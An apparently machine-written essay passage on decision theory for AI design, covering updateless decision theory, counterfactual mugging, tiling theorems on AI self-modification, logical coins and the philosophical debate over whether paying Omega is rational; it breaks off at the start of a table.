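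An AI that doesn't update on its observations still needs an account of what depends on its decision rule. When an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with the same source code, there is nothing to observe, and updateless CDT still defects because the agent's rule has no physical effect on its twin's. Updateless EDT cooperates because the agent's rule is evidence about the twin's. The theory in *Functional Decision Theory* also cooperates, because it treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and assumes that everything that depends on that output, including the twin's choice, changes with it.

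The theories also differ in what information they need. An updateless EDT agent can learn by watching which rules other agents follow and how they fare. An updateless CDT agent needs results from an experiment that randomly assigns rules to agents. Functional decision theory needs to know the effects of changing a mathematical function's output, and the causal-graphs paper points out that nobody can yet say how an agent would discover these, even in principle. According to the paper, updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it and functional decision theory seem to differ only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

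### An AI that fails to coordinate with itself

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agree about the mugging because the AI has only one response to choose, but they can disagree when it has several. In an example from Demski and his co-authors, an experimenter asks an AI to press a red button or a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now its second turn and asks again. The AI gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs on both turns.

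Suppose that on its second turn the AI assigns probability *g* to having pressed green on the first, and doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about the earlier one. Pressing green is then worth $10 × *g*, and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − *g*), so green is better only if *g* is more than one third. If a UDT 1.0 agent's prior makes it expect to press red on both turns, it will do so and collect $5, and its expectation will have been correct.

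UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and chooses green on both turns. UDT 1.0 would do the same if the AI could not tell the turns apart, because it would then be choosing a single response to a single observation. In a similar game described on LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the AI the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The AI gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.0 can end up choosing $10, while UDT 1.1 always chooses $20.

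A prior that treats the AI's choices as closely linked would help here. If the AI is nearly certain that its two presses match, green is worth nearly $10 and red nearly $5. But the same prior would be useless in a game that pays only if the presses differ, because the AI would expect to win nothing whichever button it pressed. UDT 1.1 can win that game by choosing "red first, green second", provided it breaks ties the same way on both turns.

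Alice's card game contains a mild form of this trap. If Alice is certain that she would show a high card, she loses 50 cents on average whether she shows or hides a low one, so UDT 1.0 gives her no reason to hide it. But she can easily escape the trap, because even a small chance that she would hide a high card makes hiding a low one better.

UDT 1.1 avoids such traps but needs far more computation than UDT 1.0. If the AI can make 100 different observations and has two possible acts after each, UDT 1.0 compares two options whenever it has to act, while UDT 1.1 has to compare 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, before it does anything.

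### Would the AI keep the rule?

Whichever version the designer chooses must also tile, meaning that the AI has no reason to edit it out. Earlier research on tiling studied agents that act only when they can prove that an act meets some standard. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. These agents therefore struggle to trust successors that reason as they do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport avoid this obstacle by studying agents that use probabilities. As far as they know, nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT before them.

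In the model, some acts are self-modifying, meaning they force the AI's responses to certain observations. Each such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, the counterpart of rewiring a circuit with a soldering iron is convincingly pretending to rewire it. To find a policy's effective behaviour, you replace every self-modifying act with its counterpart and change the policy itself to include the responses those acts would have forced.

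The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which requires any two policies with the same effective behaviour to have the same expected utility. A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair in this sense, since an agent can walk another way, but one that punishes them for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, because an unfair world could punish any agent that did not modify itself.

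For every self-modifying policy, some ordinary policy has the same effective behaviour, and by Policy Fairness the two are equally good. So no self-modifying policy can be better than all the ordinary ones, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

In the mugging, the AI gains nothing by deleting its disposition to pay after it hears "tails", because a policy that includes the deletion is effectively a policy of refusing. However, the theorem allows ties. An AI might be indifferent between paying and first rewriting itself into a different program that also pays, and the proof does not rule out the rewrite.

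UDT 1.0 needs a further assumption because it can have a reason to modify itself in the button game. An AI that expects to press red on its second turn would gain if it could press green on its first turn and force its later self to do the same. Pressing green twice is worth $10, while pressing red twice is worth $5. Demski and his co-authors rule out such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the AI actually follows, then each of that policy's responses, considered alone, must look at least as good as the AI's actual response. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but switching only one press to green looks worse.

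With both assumptions, the theorem follows by contradiction. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers some self-modifying act. Policy Fairness implies that the AI's policy is no better than the ordinary policy with the same effective behaviour. Policy Coordination then implies that the ordinary policy's response at that point looks at least as good as the self-modifying act. But that response isn't self-modifying, so the AI can't have strictly preferred to modify itself.

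The three authors call their results only mathematical sketches. They find the theorem for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying because one calculation selects the whole policy, so no part of the agent really has to trust another. A powerful AI could not work out all its responses at once and would have to do new thinking when it met a new situation. They therefore want theorems that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, under which an agent must be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do.

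UDT 1.0 fits this requirement better, because it considers one response at a time while uncertain about the others. But in the theorem above, the AI trusts itself only because of Policy Coordination, the assumption that its separate choices combine well. The authors call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

They therefore prove another theorem for UDT 1.0, in which the AI knows only that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 formula. Each self-modifying act may change only one response and may not force further self-modification. An assumption about coordination still excludes the button trap. Another assumption is that the AI can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires the AI to have probabilities about its own probabilities,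 which is hard to do without contradiction.

### What the earlier self has to foresee

The tiling theorems and UDT itself both assume a fixed set of observations and a prior that covers them. The designer no longer has to specify what the AI should do about Omega, but the AI's prior must give some probability to worlds in which a predictor tosses a coin and rewards agents that would have paid. If the prior gives some probability to the losing branch but none to the reward, paying has a negative expected value and the AI refuses.

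*Embedded Agency* states that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the possible situations. Standard Bayesian theory meets this condition, because the prior contains every possibility from the start and learning only rules some of them out. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world, so its memory can't hold every way the world might be. It will sometimes have to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self didn't know enough to decide what to do about them because it had never considered them.

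## What if the coin or the prediction was settled before the AI was built?

By the time a designer writes her program, the coin may already have landed, and Omega may already have made its prediction. Omega can study the designer, work out which program she will write, and infer from that how the AI would respond to tails.

So the designer has to consider both when she learns how the coin landed and when Omega forms its prediction. The table gives the value of a paying program minus the value of a refusing one, for designers who use CDT, EDT or updateless reasoning. The values are for a fair coin and a predictor that makes no mistakes.

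| When the designer writes the program | Causal designer | Evidential designer | Updateless designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin not yet tossed, prediction still to come | +$4,950 | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Coin tossed but unknown, prediction still to come | +$4,950 | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Coin unknown, prediction already made | −$50 | −$50 to +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Coin known to have landed tails | −$100 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

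A toss that has already happened makes no difference to a designer who doesn't know the result. She still gives heads a probability of one half, and her program still causes Omega's later prediction.

An earlier prediction does make a difference. Suppose Omega studied the designer yesterday and she writes the program today. If she reasons causally, she assigns some probability *r* to Omega having predicted payment, and she treats *r* as fixed whatever she writes. A paying program is then worth ½ × *r* × $10,000 − $50 and a refusing program ½ × *r* × $10,000, so paying is worth $50 less for any value of *r*.

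An evidential designer treats her choice as evidence about yesterday's prediction. Let *d* be the probability that Omega predicted payment given that she writes a paying program, minus the same probability given that she writes a refusing one. By her reckoning, the paying program is worth $5,000 × *d* − $50 more than the refusing one, so she writes it if *d* is above one percentage point.

Whether *d* is that large depends on what Omega looked at. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws a causal graph of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor may use two kinds of evidence. Age, sex and education can influence which decision theory a person holds, while eye movements, body language and neural activity can be effects of it. If Omega used only the designer's age, sex and education, and she knows these facts about herself, her choice gives her no further evidence about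 the prediction, so *d* is zero and she values the paying program at −$50, as the causal designer does. If Omega read her neural activity, her choice may still be good evidence of what Omega found.

Causal and evidential designers who know that the coin landed tails both see a paying program as a certain loss of $100. The updateless designer still judges by the prior, but her choice depends on what Omega predicts. If Omega only examines the program that exists and works out how it would respond to tails, a designer who learns the result first can write a paying program after heads and a refusing one after tails. She averages $5,000, which is $50 more than if she always wrote a paying program, so even an updateless designer would write the refusing program after tails. She should write the paying program after tails only if Omega, on heads, considers what she *would have written* had she learned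 of tails. The last row of the table assumes that Omega does this.

### The cut-off in a causal agent's successor

The −$50 in the table also explains a claim in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. The claim is about "son of CDT", the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into. Suppose a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and will face Newcomb's problem at 9am. If Omega is going to scan it at 8am, the rewrite will affect the prediction, so the agent wants its later self to take one box. If Omega scanned it at 6am, the agent believes it can't influence the prediction, so it wants its later self to take both boxes.

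Omega is just as accurate in the second case, because an Omega that scans the agent at 6am can foresee the rewrite and so knows what will be running at 9am. The agent treats the two scans differently only because one comes before its choice.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* concludes that the successor would use CDT for correlations formed before 7am and "logical decision theory", a family that includes UDT and functional decision theory, for later ones. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the successor would cooperate with a clone made after 7am but defect against one made earlier, even if that clone made the same change to itself at the same time. According to the article, every later generation of agents descended from the successor would inherit the same cut-off.

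A causal designer would therefore write an AI that pays an Omega that has examined the AI, but refuses an Omega that examined only the designer before she chose the program. Treating earlier predictions as fixed can also make an AI vulnerable to blackmail. In one variant of the virus case, the researcher obtains the AI's original source code, and the AI can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent sees no point in committing to refuse, because the researcher copied its code before it could make the commitment. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus and collects his $100 million.

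One LessWrong reader doubted that a CDT agent would build a successor with the cut-off. The reader imagined a CDT agent that wants only to make paperclips and can hand control to a successor with or without the cut-off. The reader argued that the one without it would win more in Newcomb's problems and so make more paperclips, and that CDT recommends whatever causes the most paperclips. But the choice of successor doesn't cause a prediction that Omega has already made. The reader then recognised having assumed, without stating it, that creating a successor would force Omega to update its prediction. Under that assumption, the prediction is still to come, so CDT does recommend a successor that takes one box.

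A strict CDT agent designing the AI has a motive to write the exception for old predictions, although somebody argued in another discussion that it doesn't. If Omega has already made its prediction, the exception saves the AI $100 whenever the coin lands tails, so the causal designer values it at $50 on average.

Designers who reason this way do badly as a group. If Omega studies a thousand causal designers before they write their programs, it predicts that each will write a program that refuses to pay, and they get nothing. A thousand updateless designers would average $4,950 each. A causal designer can accept these figures and still say that a paying program would leave her worse off, given what Omega has already predicted about her.

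### When the coin is a mathematical fact

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on an even digit. Later writers call such a mathematical fact a logical coin. It resembles a coin because whoever chose the agent's policy was uncertain about it then, even if Omega and the agent both know it when Omega asks for money. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different.

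The result of a logical coin is settled before any AI is built, but that doesn't matter to a designer who doesn't know it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi but has to write a successor that can. Deciding whether the successor should pay if asked amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each possibility a probability of one half accepts, so it writes a successor that pays even after proving that the digit is even, when it is as certain of this as it is that 2 + 2 = 4.

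The AI's choice is also harder for Omega to predict. With an ordinary coin, Omega can run the AI's program on the input "tails" and see what it does. But the 10,001st digit is 5, so an AI that computes it will find that it is odd, and running the program won't show what the AI would do if the digit were even.

An AI could exploit this by paying only if it finds that the digit is odd. If the digit was odd, an Omega that simply ran the program would see the AI pay and would reward it. If the digit was even, the AI would keep its $100. Over many digits it would average $5,000, again $50 more than an AI that always pays.

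Nesov's Omega prevents this by performing "surgery" on the program. It finds the part that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with "no", and runs the altered program. An AI that pays only when the digit is odd will then refuse to pay, so it gets no reward.

One commenter objected that the result of the surgery depends on how Omega carries it out, so there is no objective answer to what the program would have done. The commenter also asked what Omega would do if the "coin" were the evenness of zero. Nesov replied that a program's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one identifiable place, so Omega can change it without disturbing much else. Changing whether 1 is even would affect nearly everything the program knows about numbers.

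UDT has a similar difficulty evaluating policies that the AI won't adopt, because supposing that the AI's program gives a different output also contradicts mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would then fail, and are not sure the question is meaningful.

Some versions of the logical mugging avoid impossible worlds. Nesov suggested treating the position of the digit as random, so that Omega can test the AI on another position where the digit really is even. Omega could instead find out only what the AI would do if *told* that the digit was even, by running the program on that message, though the AI might then check the digit for itself.

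*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor that is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know the value of one bit, *b*, which the agent does know. The predictor thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. The agent can take $5 or $10. When *b* is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would take the $5 were *b* 0. The predictor can consider both values of *b* without contradiction because it doesn't know which is right. But an agent that knows *b* is 0 will take the $10 if it acts on what it knows.

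### What the AI gives up by learning the digit

An AI that might face a logical mugging has a reason to keep the digit from affecting its choices, and many reasons to use the digit elsewhere. Soto, in a 2024 essay on the limits of updatelessness, sees this as a basic trade-off. An AI that learns the digit and acts on it does better wherever the digit is useful. But in the mugging, the AI that finds an even digit no longer acts for the benefit of the one that would have found an odd digit, and neither gets the reward. Soto points out that the same choice arises for the hundredth or tenth digit of pi and for Fermat's Last Theorem.

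Suppose the AI may also appear on a quiz show that pays $1,000 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even. It wins the $1,000 every time if it uses the digit, but averages only $500 if it ignores the digit and guesses. If the AI had to follow one rule everywhere, it should ignore the digit only if logical muggings were more than about a tenth as likely as quiz shows.

An AI that could foresee both situations could commit to using the digit on the quiz show and ignoring it in the mugging. Soto accepts this, but notes that an AI usually can't tell in advance where using a fact will help or hurt. A list of permitted uses has the same weakness as a list of precommitments, because somebody has to think of the cases first.

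Soto argues that an AI that learns everything and then decides which facts to use still faces the same problem when it makes that decision. If the decision depends on the facts, an AI that finds an even digit can decide to use it and refuse to pay. An AI whose decision doesn't depend on the facts is just being updateless.

Soto agrees that an updateless AI can learn a fact and still not let a particular act depend on it. The AI can think for as long as it likes about whether to ignore the result of an ordinary coin flip without learning the result, but thinking about which mathematical facts to ignore may reveal some of them. The AI has to decide which ones to ignore using whatever mathematics it has already done, and it may decide badly.

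### Updating on computations but not on observations

A reader of Soto's essay proposed a compromise in which the AI would update on everything it computes but remain updateless about what it observes. It would still pay after an ordinary coin landed tails, because it learns the result by observation. It would also cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb's problem the reader expects to be common. It wouldn't need a permanent set of probabilities for mathematical statements, or have to keep caring about worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5.

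In a logical mugging, the compromise discourages clear thinking. The reader's first reason for the compromise was that it never does this, which would also help with commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before they learn more. But an AI that can compute the digit will refuse to pay if it finds that the digit is even, and Omega will foresee this. If the AI expects the mugging before it has computed the digit, it would give up as much as $4,950 to avoid computing it. An updateful AI has the same reason to avoid hearing how an ordinary coin landed.

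The reader accepts that the AI would do poorly in a world with many logical muggings, but doubts that they are common. The reader suggests that if one is coming, the AI could commit itself in another way, such as by building another agent that will pay. Soto answers that the AI would have to choose its commitment before thinking much, so it might choose a bad one. The reader had not offered this as a full solution, and is willing to lose some value for a simpler theory.

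Soto also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between computation and observation. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued against dividing truths into those that depend on meaning alone and those that depend on how the world is. The reader sees no difficulty, because once the AI has a prior over possible universes and a channel for receiving observations, whatever it works out internally counts as computation.

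The reader's definition is clear, but it oddly makes the AI's decision depend on how it learned a fact. An AI that worked out a digit itself would have done a computation and would refuse to pay, while one that read the same digit off a calculator would have made an observation and would pay. Treating all mathematical facts as computations would fix this example but not every other one. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagines an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Anyone who can solve the problem can open the safe, so not knowing what is inside feels just like not knowing the answer.

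Soto also worries that some competing AIs might gain by refusing to update on certain mathematical facts, even if every AI could agree on what counts as a computation. He would follow the compromise if he were sure all the others would too, but he thinks this is unlikely, because AIs may start with different priors and make commitments before their beliefs converge. He expects logical muggings to be rare, though he thinks bargaining between AIs could produce situations with the same structure.

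### How far back should the designer's ignorance reach?

If the AI is to ignore some mathematical facts when it decides whether to pay, the designer has to choose which facts its prior includes. One natural choice is to include only what she knows when she writes the program. If she can't compute the 10,000th digit, the bet is worth $4,950 to her. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a write-up of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise says that a "stupid" agent, one that can't compute the logical coin, should agree to pay. If she already knows that the digit is 8, the bet is a certain loss of $100.

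This choice makes practical sense because the designer is placing the bet and these are her odds. But it makes the AI's behaviour depend on when she happened to write the program. If she had spent another day computing digits of pi, she would have written a different one. Two designers with the same values might produce AIs that fail to cooperate only because one designer stopped calculating earlier.

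She could try to remove the accident by going back further, to a prior that contains less mathematics. That prior must still include some arithmetic, because the AI needs it to work out that paying is worth $4,950. Another proposal is to let the AI think for a short, fixed time, which somebody still has to choose, and then pick the successor program that looks best and run it. The successor could then compute digits where that helps and ignore them where it doesn't.

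Nesov's random position can avoid some of these difficulties. Even a designer who knows the first million digits of pi may not know which one Omega will pick. If Omega picks without regard to whether the digit is odd or even, she can give each result a probability of about one half without pretending to be ignorant of any mathematics. A program that pays is then worth about $4,950 per encounter.

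This depends on how Omega picks the digit. A swindler could look up the digits, choose an even one every time, and collect $100 from every AI that treats each digit as a fair coin. Nesov stipulates that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. Soto suggests that the player could supply a random number before learning what the game is. Without such an assurance, the designer has to estimate how often Omega would pick an even digit, and her program should refuse if her estimate is above about 99%.

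One participant in an early discussion of logical coins called it "cheating" to bring in a prior over the Omegas an agent might meet, because the question was about one particular mugging. That objection is weaker against a designer, whose program must handle whichever muggings the AI meets. But if she knows the digit and knows that Omega will ask about it, only a prior that leaves out some of what she knows can recommend paying. Soto's work with Demski on this problem did not produce a rule for choosing such a prior, and their framework left what an agent should update on as a free parameter.

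## Is it rational for the AI to pay once it knows it has lost?

A designer can be sure that it's better to write a program that pays and still doubt that her AI acts rationally when it hands over the $100. Settling the doubt wouldn't change the program's expected value, but it might change what the AI does, because a capable AI that examines its own reasons may drop a policy it comes to see as a mistake. Suppose the coin is ordinary, everyone agrees it was fair, and the AI has just heard that it landed tails.

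### The argument for refusing

The argument for refusing has three premises.

1. The AI knows that the coin landed tails.
2. Given tails, paying costs the AI $100 and brings it nothing it values.
3. The rational act is the one that does best by the agent's values, given what the agent now knows.

If all three are true, the AI should refuse. When Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, he wrote that giving up the $100 "seems absurd" once you have lost the coin toss.

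Some people who would pay deny that the AI can know how the coin landed. Omega might make its prediction by running a copy of the AI and telling the copy "tails", and the copy would then have the same evidence as an AI that had really lost. Let *s* be the AI's probability that it is the copy. If it is, paying earns the real AI $10,000, and if it isn't, paying costs $100. An AI that wants the real AI to have the money should pay if

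*s* × $10,000 > (1 − *s*) × $100,

which means that *s* must be above 1/101, or about 1%. Even a CDT agent would pay on these grounds, because the copy's answer causes the reward.

Julian Stastny examines this reasoning in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) and notes that it breaks the rule that Omega is honest, since Omega would be telling the copy "tails" when the coin had landed heads. An exact copy of a powerful AI might also need too much computation to run, and a simpler copy might answer differently. Or Omega could change the copy's goal. If the real AI's goal is to make paperclips and the copy's is to make staplers, Omega still learns how the algorithm responds, but the copy has no reason to earn money for the real AI. An Omega that can work out the answer by analysing the code doesn't need a copy. So the suspicion of being a copy is a good reason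 to pay some predictors, but the AI in the standard case knows that it has lost.

The designer could build an AI that cares how its counterpart fares in the winning branch, in which case paying the $100 gets it something it values. But she could equally build an AI that cares only about money in the actual world, and that AI's payment is the one that needs defending.

That leaves the claim that a rational act does best given present knowledge. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) defends a narrow form of this claim, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain what the world is like and what each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. After tails, the AI can either lose $100 or lose nothing, so by this principle it should refuse to pay.

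One defender of paying replied with a bet. A good predictor offers you a wager on a fair coin toss. If you call it wrong, you can pay $1 or back out. If you call it right, the predictor gives you $2, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after a wrong call. Someone who always pays gains 50 cents a toss on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out after every loss, so they never collect when they win.

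MacAskill could accept all of this and still say that the bet shows only how useful it is to be a person who pays. His opponents think an agent should maximise utility as judged before the coin lands, so they reply that Guaranteed Payoffs assumes what they deny. They are right that the principle can't settle the dispute, because it restates the third premise for cases of certainty, where the premise is most attractive, without giving a separate reason to believe it.

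### The argument for paying

The argument for paying also has three premises.

1. Judged before the toss, the best policy is to pay.
2. A rational agent keeps to the best policy, even after it learns how the coin landed.
3. A decision theory that wants to replace itself is defective, and theories that refuse to pay want to replace themselves.

The first is arithmetic once we fix the odds and the stakes. The second directly implies that the AI should pay, and the third is meant to persuade people who don't find the second obvious.

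One objection to keeping to the best policy is that Nesov's AI never adopted it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to taking one box will usually find the million there, so acting committed amounts to being committed. By the same reasoning, an AI that acts in the mugging as if it had never committed to paying had made no such commitment, and it keeps its $100.

A defender can reply that every agent's way of making decisions comes from evolution, learning or a designer, and that the planning happened at that stage. Anybody who thinks about counterfactual muggings before meeting one is doing similar planning, since they are choosing how to reason in future cases. This explains well why an agent would be disposed to pay, but it is less clear that somebody else's planning gives the AI a reason to pay when the money is due.

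The stakes also affect how convincing the argument seems. Suppose Omega asks for your hand on tails, and would have saved your life on heads if it predicted that you would give up the hand. Giving up the hand is still the best policy for anyone who would risk a hand on a coin flip that could save their life. The argument for keeping to the policy is as strong as before, yet many people who would pay $100 would keep the hand. Paying Omega may appeal to people partly because $100 is a small loss.

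### Three ways of choosing over time

Philosophers who study choices made in sequence know this conflict well. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) compares naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers. To see how they differ, suppose the AI hears about Omega's game before the toss and can spend $50 on a lock that will force it to pay on tails.

A naive AI picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. It plans to pay, sees no need for the lock, and then refuses when the coin lands tails, so it gets nothing instead of the $4,950 it expected. A sophisticated AI predicts its later choice and plans around it. It foresees that it would refuse, so it buys the lock and averages $4,900. If nobody is selling locks, it correctly expects to get nothing. A resolute AI plans to pay and then pays because that was the plan, so it averages $4,950 whether or not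 a lock is for sale.

McClennen counts it as an advantage of resolute choosers that they don't spend money on devices that bind them to their plans. But if "resolute" means that an AI can bind itself internally, the AI in effect has such a device for free, and both sides agree that an AI bound to pay will pay. Resoluteness supports the argument for paying only if the AI remains free to refuse and treats its earlier plan as a reason to pay. Even then, resolute choice covers only plans the agent made, while an updateless AI also keeps to plans it would have made.

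David Gauthier, another defender of keeping to plans, proposed a test that gives a different answer in the mugging. Roughly, an agent should continue with a plan if it now expects to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. Parfit's hitchhiker passes, because paying the driver in town is better than never having left the desert. An AI that has lost Omega's toss fails, because it would be $100 better off if it had never had a policy of paying.

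Gauthier once argued that it could be rational to carry out a threat that had failed to deter, but he later gave up that view. Under his revised test, it is rational to commit only to plans that still leave the agent better off, much as Demski separates all-upside cases from mixed-upside ones. An AI that followed this test would seem reasonable at every step, but Omega would foresee that it would refuse to pay, so the AI would never collect the $10,000.

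### Should a decision theory recommend itself?

In his essay on updatelessness, Soto called CDT and EDT dynamically unstable, because they favour committing to pay and then favour refusing. A reader objected that a sophisticated agent refuses and is still dynamically consistent. An agent is inconsistent only if it makes a plan and then fails to follow it, and a sophisticated agent that can't bind itself never plans to pay.

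Wei Dai answered with a different test, in which an agent passes if it would keep its decision theory when it could rewrite itself to use any other. The sophisticated agent fails because, before hearing how the coin landed, it would rewrite itself into an agent that pays. The reader said this sounded like the self-recommendation test that Skyrms and Meacham had discussed, and cited a 2023 paper by Richard Pettigrew in which a theory passes if it counts itself among the permissible choices. The reader agreed that sophisticated choice might fail but thought the answer could depend on how one interprets it.

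Soto then explained that by a stable theory he meant one whose followers act the same whether or not they can make commitments. The reader replied that counting instability as a fault would then beg the question. A sophisticated agent agrees that it would benefit from a way to commit itself, but that doesn't make its choices without one irrational.

According to Demski, one reason to treat the failure as a fault is that a theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. But whether a theory recommends switching depends on what it has to evaluate. If an EDT agent asks which theory will choose best by the probabilities it will have when it acts, it will pick EDT, but this test is circular, and many other theories could pass a similar one. If the agent asks which theory does best by its present probabilities, it will pick an updateless theory before the toss and EDT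 once it has heard "tails".

So the test counts against refusing only if the AI takes it before the toss, and the two sides disagree about whether that earlier judgement should still govern the AI afterwards. The updateless agent has the advantage of approving of itself both before and after the toss. That matters a great deal to a designer who wants a program that lasts, but a critic can deny that lasting is the same as being rational.

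Critics also note that a rational agent can have reasons to change itself in almost any way. If a powerful being paid millions to agents that believed Paris was in Ohio, an agent might benefit from acquiring that belief, but the belief would still be false. Defenders of paying reply that Omega rewards agents only for what they would do if asked for money, not for holding a particular belief or theory. This makes the mugging a fairer test than the Paris case, but the critics' objection still holds because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts with different results.

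### Good programs that act irrationally

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer move him and the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug was rational, though what the man does under its influence is irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". On his view, a designer can be right to write a program that pays, even though the program acts irrationally each time it pays.

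Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises a difficulty for agents that must form such a disposition by reasoning. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account by morning, and you are free not to drink. You know at midnight that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for doing the thing intended, and that a reward for the intention alone is not such a reason.

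A designer can avoid the difficulty by writing a program that drinks. But an AI that decides what to do by working out what is rational is more like Kavka's person than like a machine with a fixed response. Gauthier thought the person should drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. An AI that agreed with Parfit would need some other motive, or a part of its program that its reasoning couldn't override.

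Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the functional decision theory (FDT) paper for a philosophy journal, relies on the same distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He regards it as well known that being irrational is sometimes better for you, and he denies that this makes the supposedly irrational choice rational. In his clearest example, you can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because agents that refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Similarly, an AI that has lost the toss can no longer get the $10,000.

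Schwarz accepts that an engineer might ask which decision rule would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. But the answer depends on the environment, which might include somebody who sets out to punish agents that use FDT. He would rather change what the agent wants. An agent that follows causal decision theory will refuse to pay a blackmailer if it has enough pride, and will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it cares about its twin.

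This is harder to do for the mugging, because nobody in the actual world benefits from the payment. A designer could give a causal AI a liking for paying Omega that was worth $101 to it. But like an AI with a fixed list of commitments, it would pay even at odds that made refusing the better policy. To fix this, she would have to make the liking depend on the odds and the stakes, and the AI would then in effect be following an updateless rule.

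In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all, so FDT recommends having them, and he ends up worse off than a causal agent in his position. A paying program doesn't need to reason this way, because the engineer only has to consider how others respond to her own AI's disposition, whereas the man is supposing that everyone who has ever used FDT would have chosen differently.

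FDT's defenders dispute that its recommendations are irrational. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present a case in which causal reasoning rules out the best act as dominated. The two sides sometimes differ little about the facts. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* grants that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem do better on average, but argues that decision theory is about what is rational, not about what kind of agent to be. A commenter asked what purpose the word "rational" served if it didn't make anybody better off.

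### The Bomb case

The stakes are higher in MacAskill's best-known example against FDT, where you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she did predict Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you will never meet another agent again. MacAskill points out that under CDT and EDT you should take Right. Under FDT you should take Left, because if your algorithm chose Left, the predictor would have foreseen it and left out the bomb, and you would have saved $100.

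In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, Heighn, who had already answered MacAskill in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, accepts the recommendation to take Left. Heighn argues that people disposed to take Left almost never see a bomb. They burn to death with a probability of one in a trillion trillion and otherwise save $100, so their policy is better unless they value their lives at more than $100 trillion trillion. Heighn adds that the choice happens twice, once in your head and once in the predictor's simulation.

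Other defenders doubt that you are really facing a bomb. If the predictor showed a bomb and a note to her simulation of you, and you would take Left, then on seeing them you should conclude that you are almost certainly the simulation. This defence doesn't apply if she predicts in some other way, and FDT still recommends Left in that case.

In one respect, the mugging is a harder case for the defenders than Bomb. Heighn can point out that almost nobody with the policy of taking Left ever burns, but half of all agents that would pay Omega have to pay, though they lose much less. Anybody who would pay because paying is the best policy is relying on a principle that also applies to Bomb. They can refuse to take Left if they put an enormous value on their lives, but they can't refuse on the grounds that the bomb is already in the box.

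### When both sides of the coin pay

In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, paying doesn't require the agent to sacrifice money for a counterpart. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The LessWrong wiki reports the claim that this problem shows why an agent should consider both its own branch and the one it isn't in. The table shows the agent's net gain under each policy.

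| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
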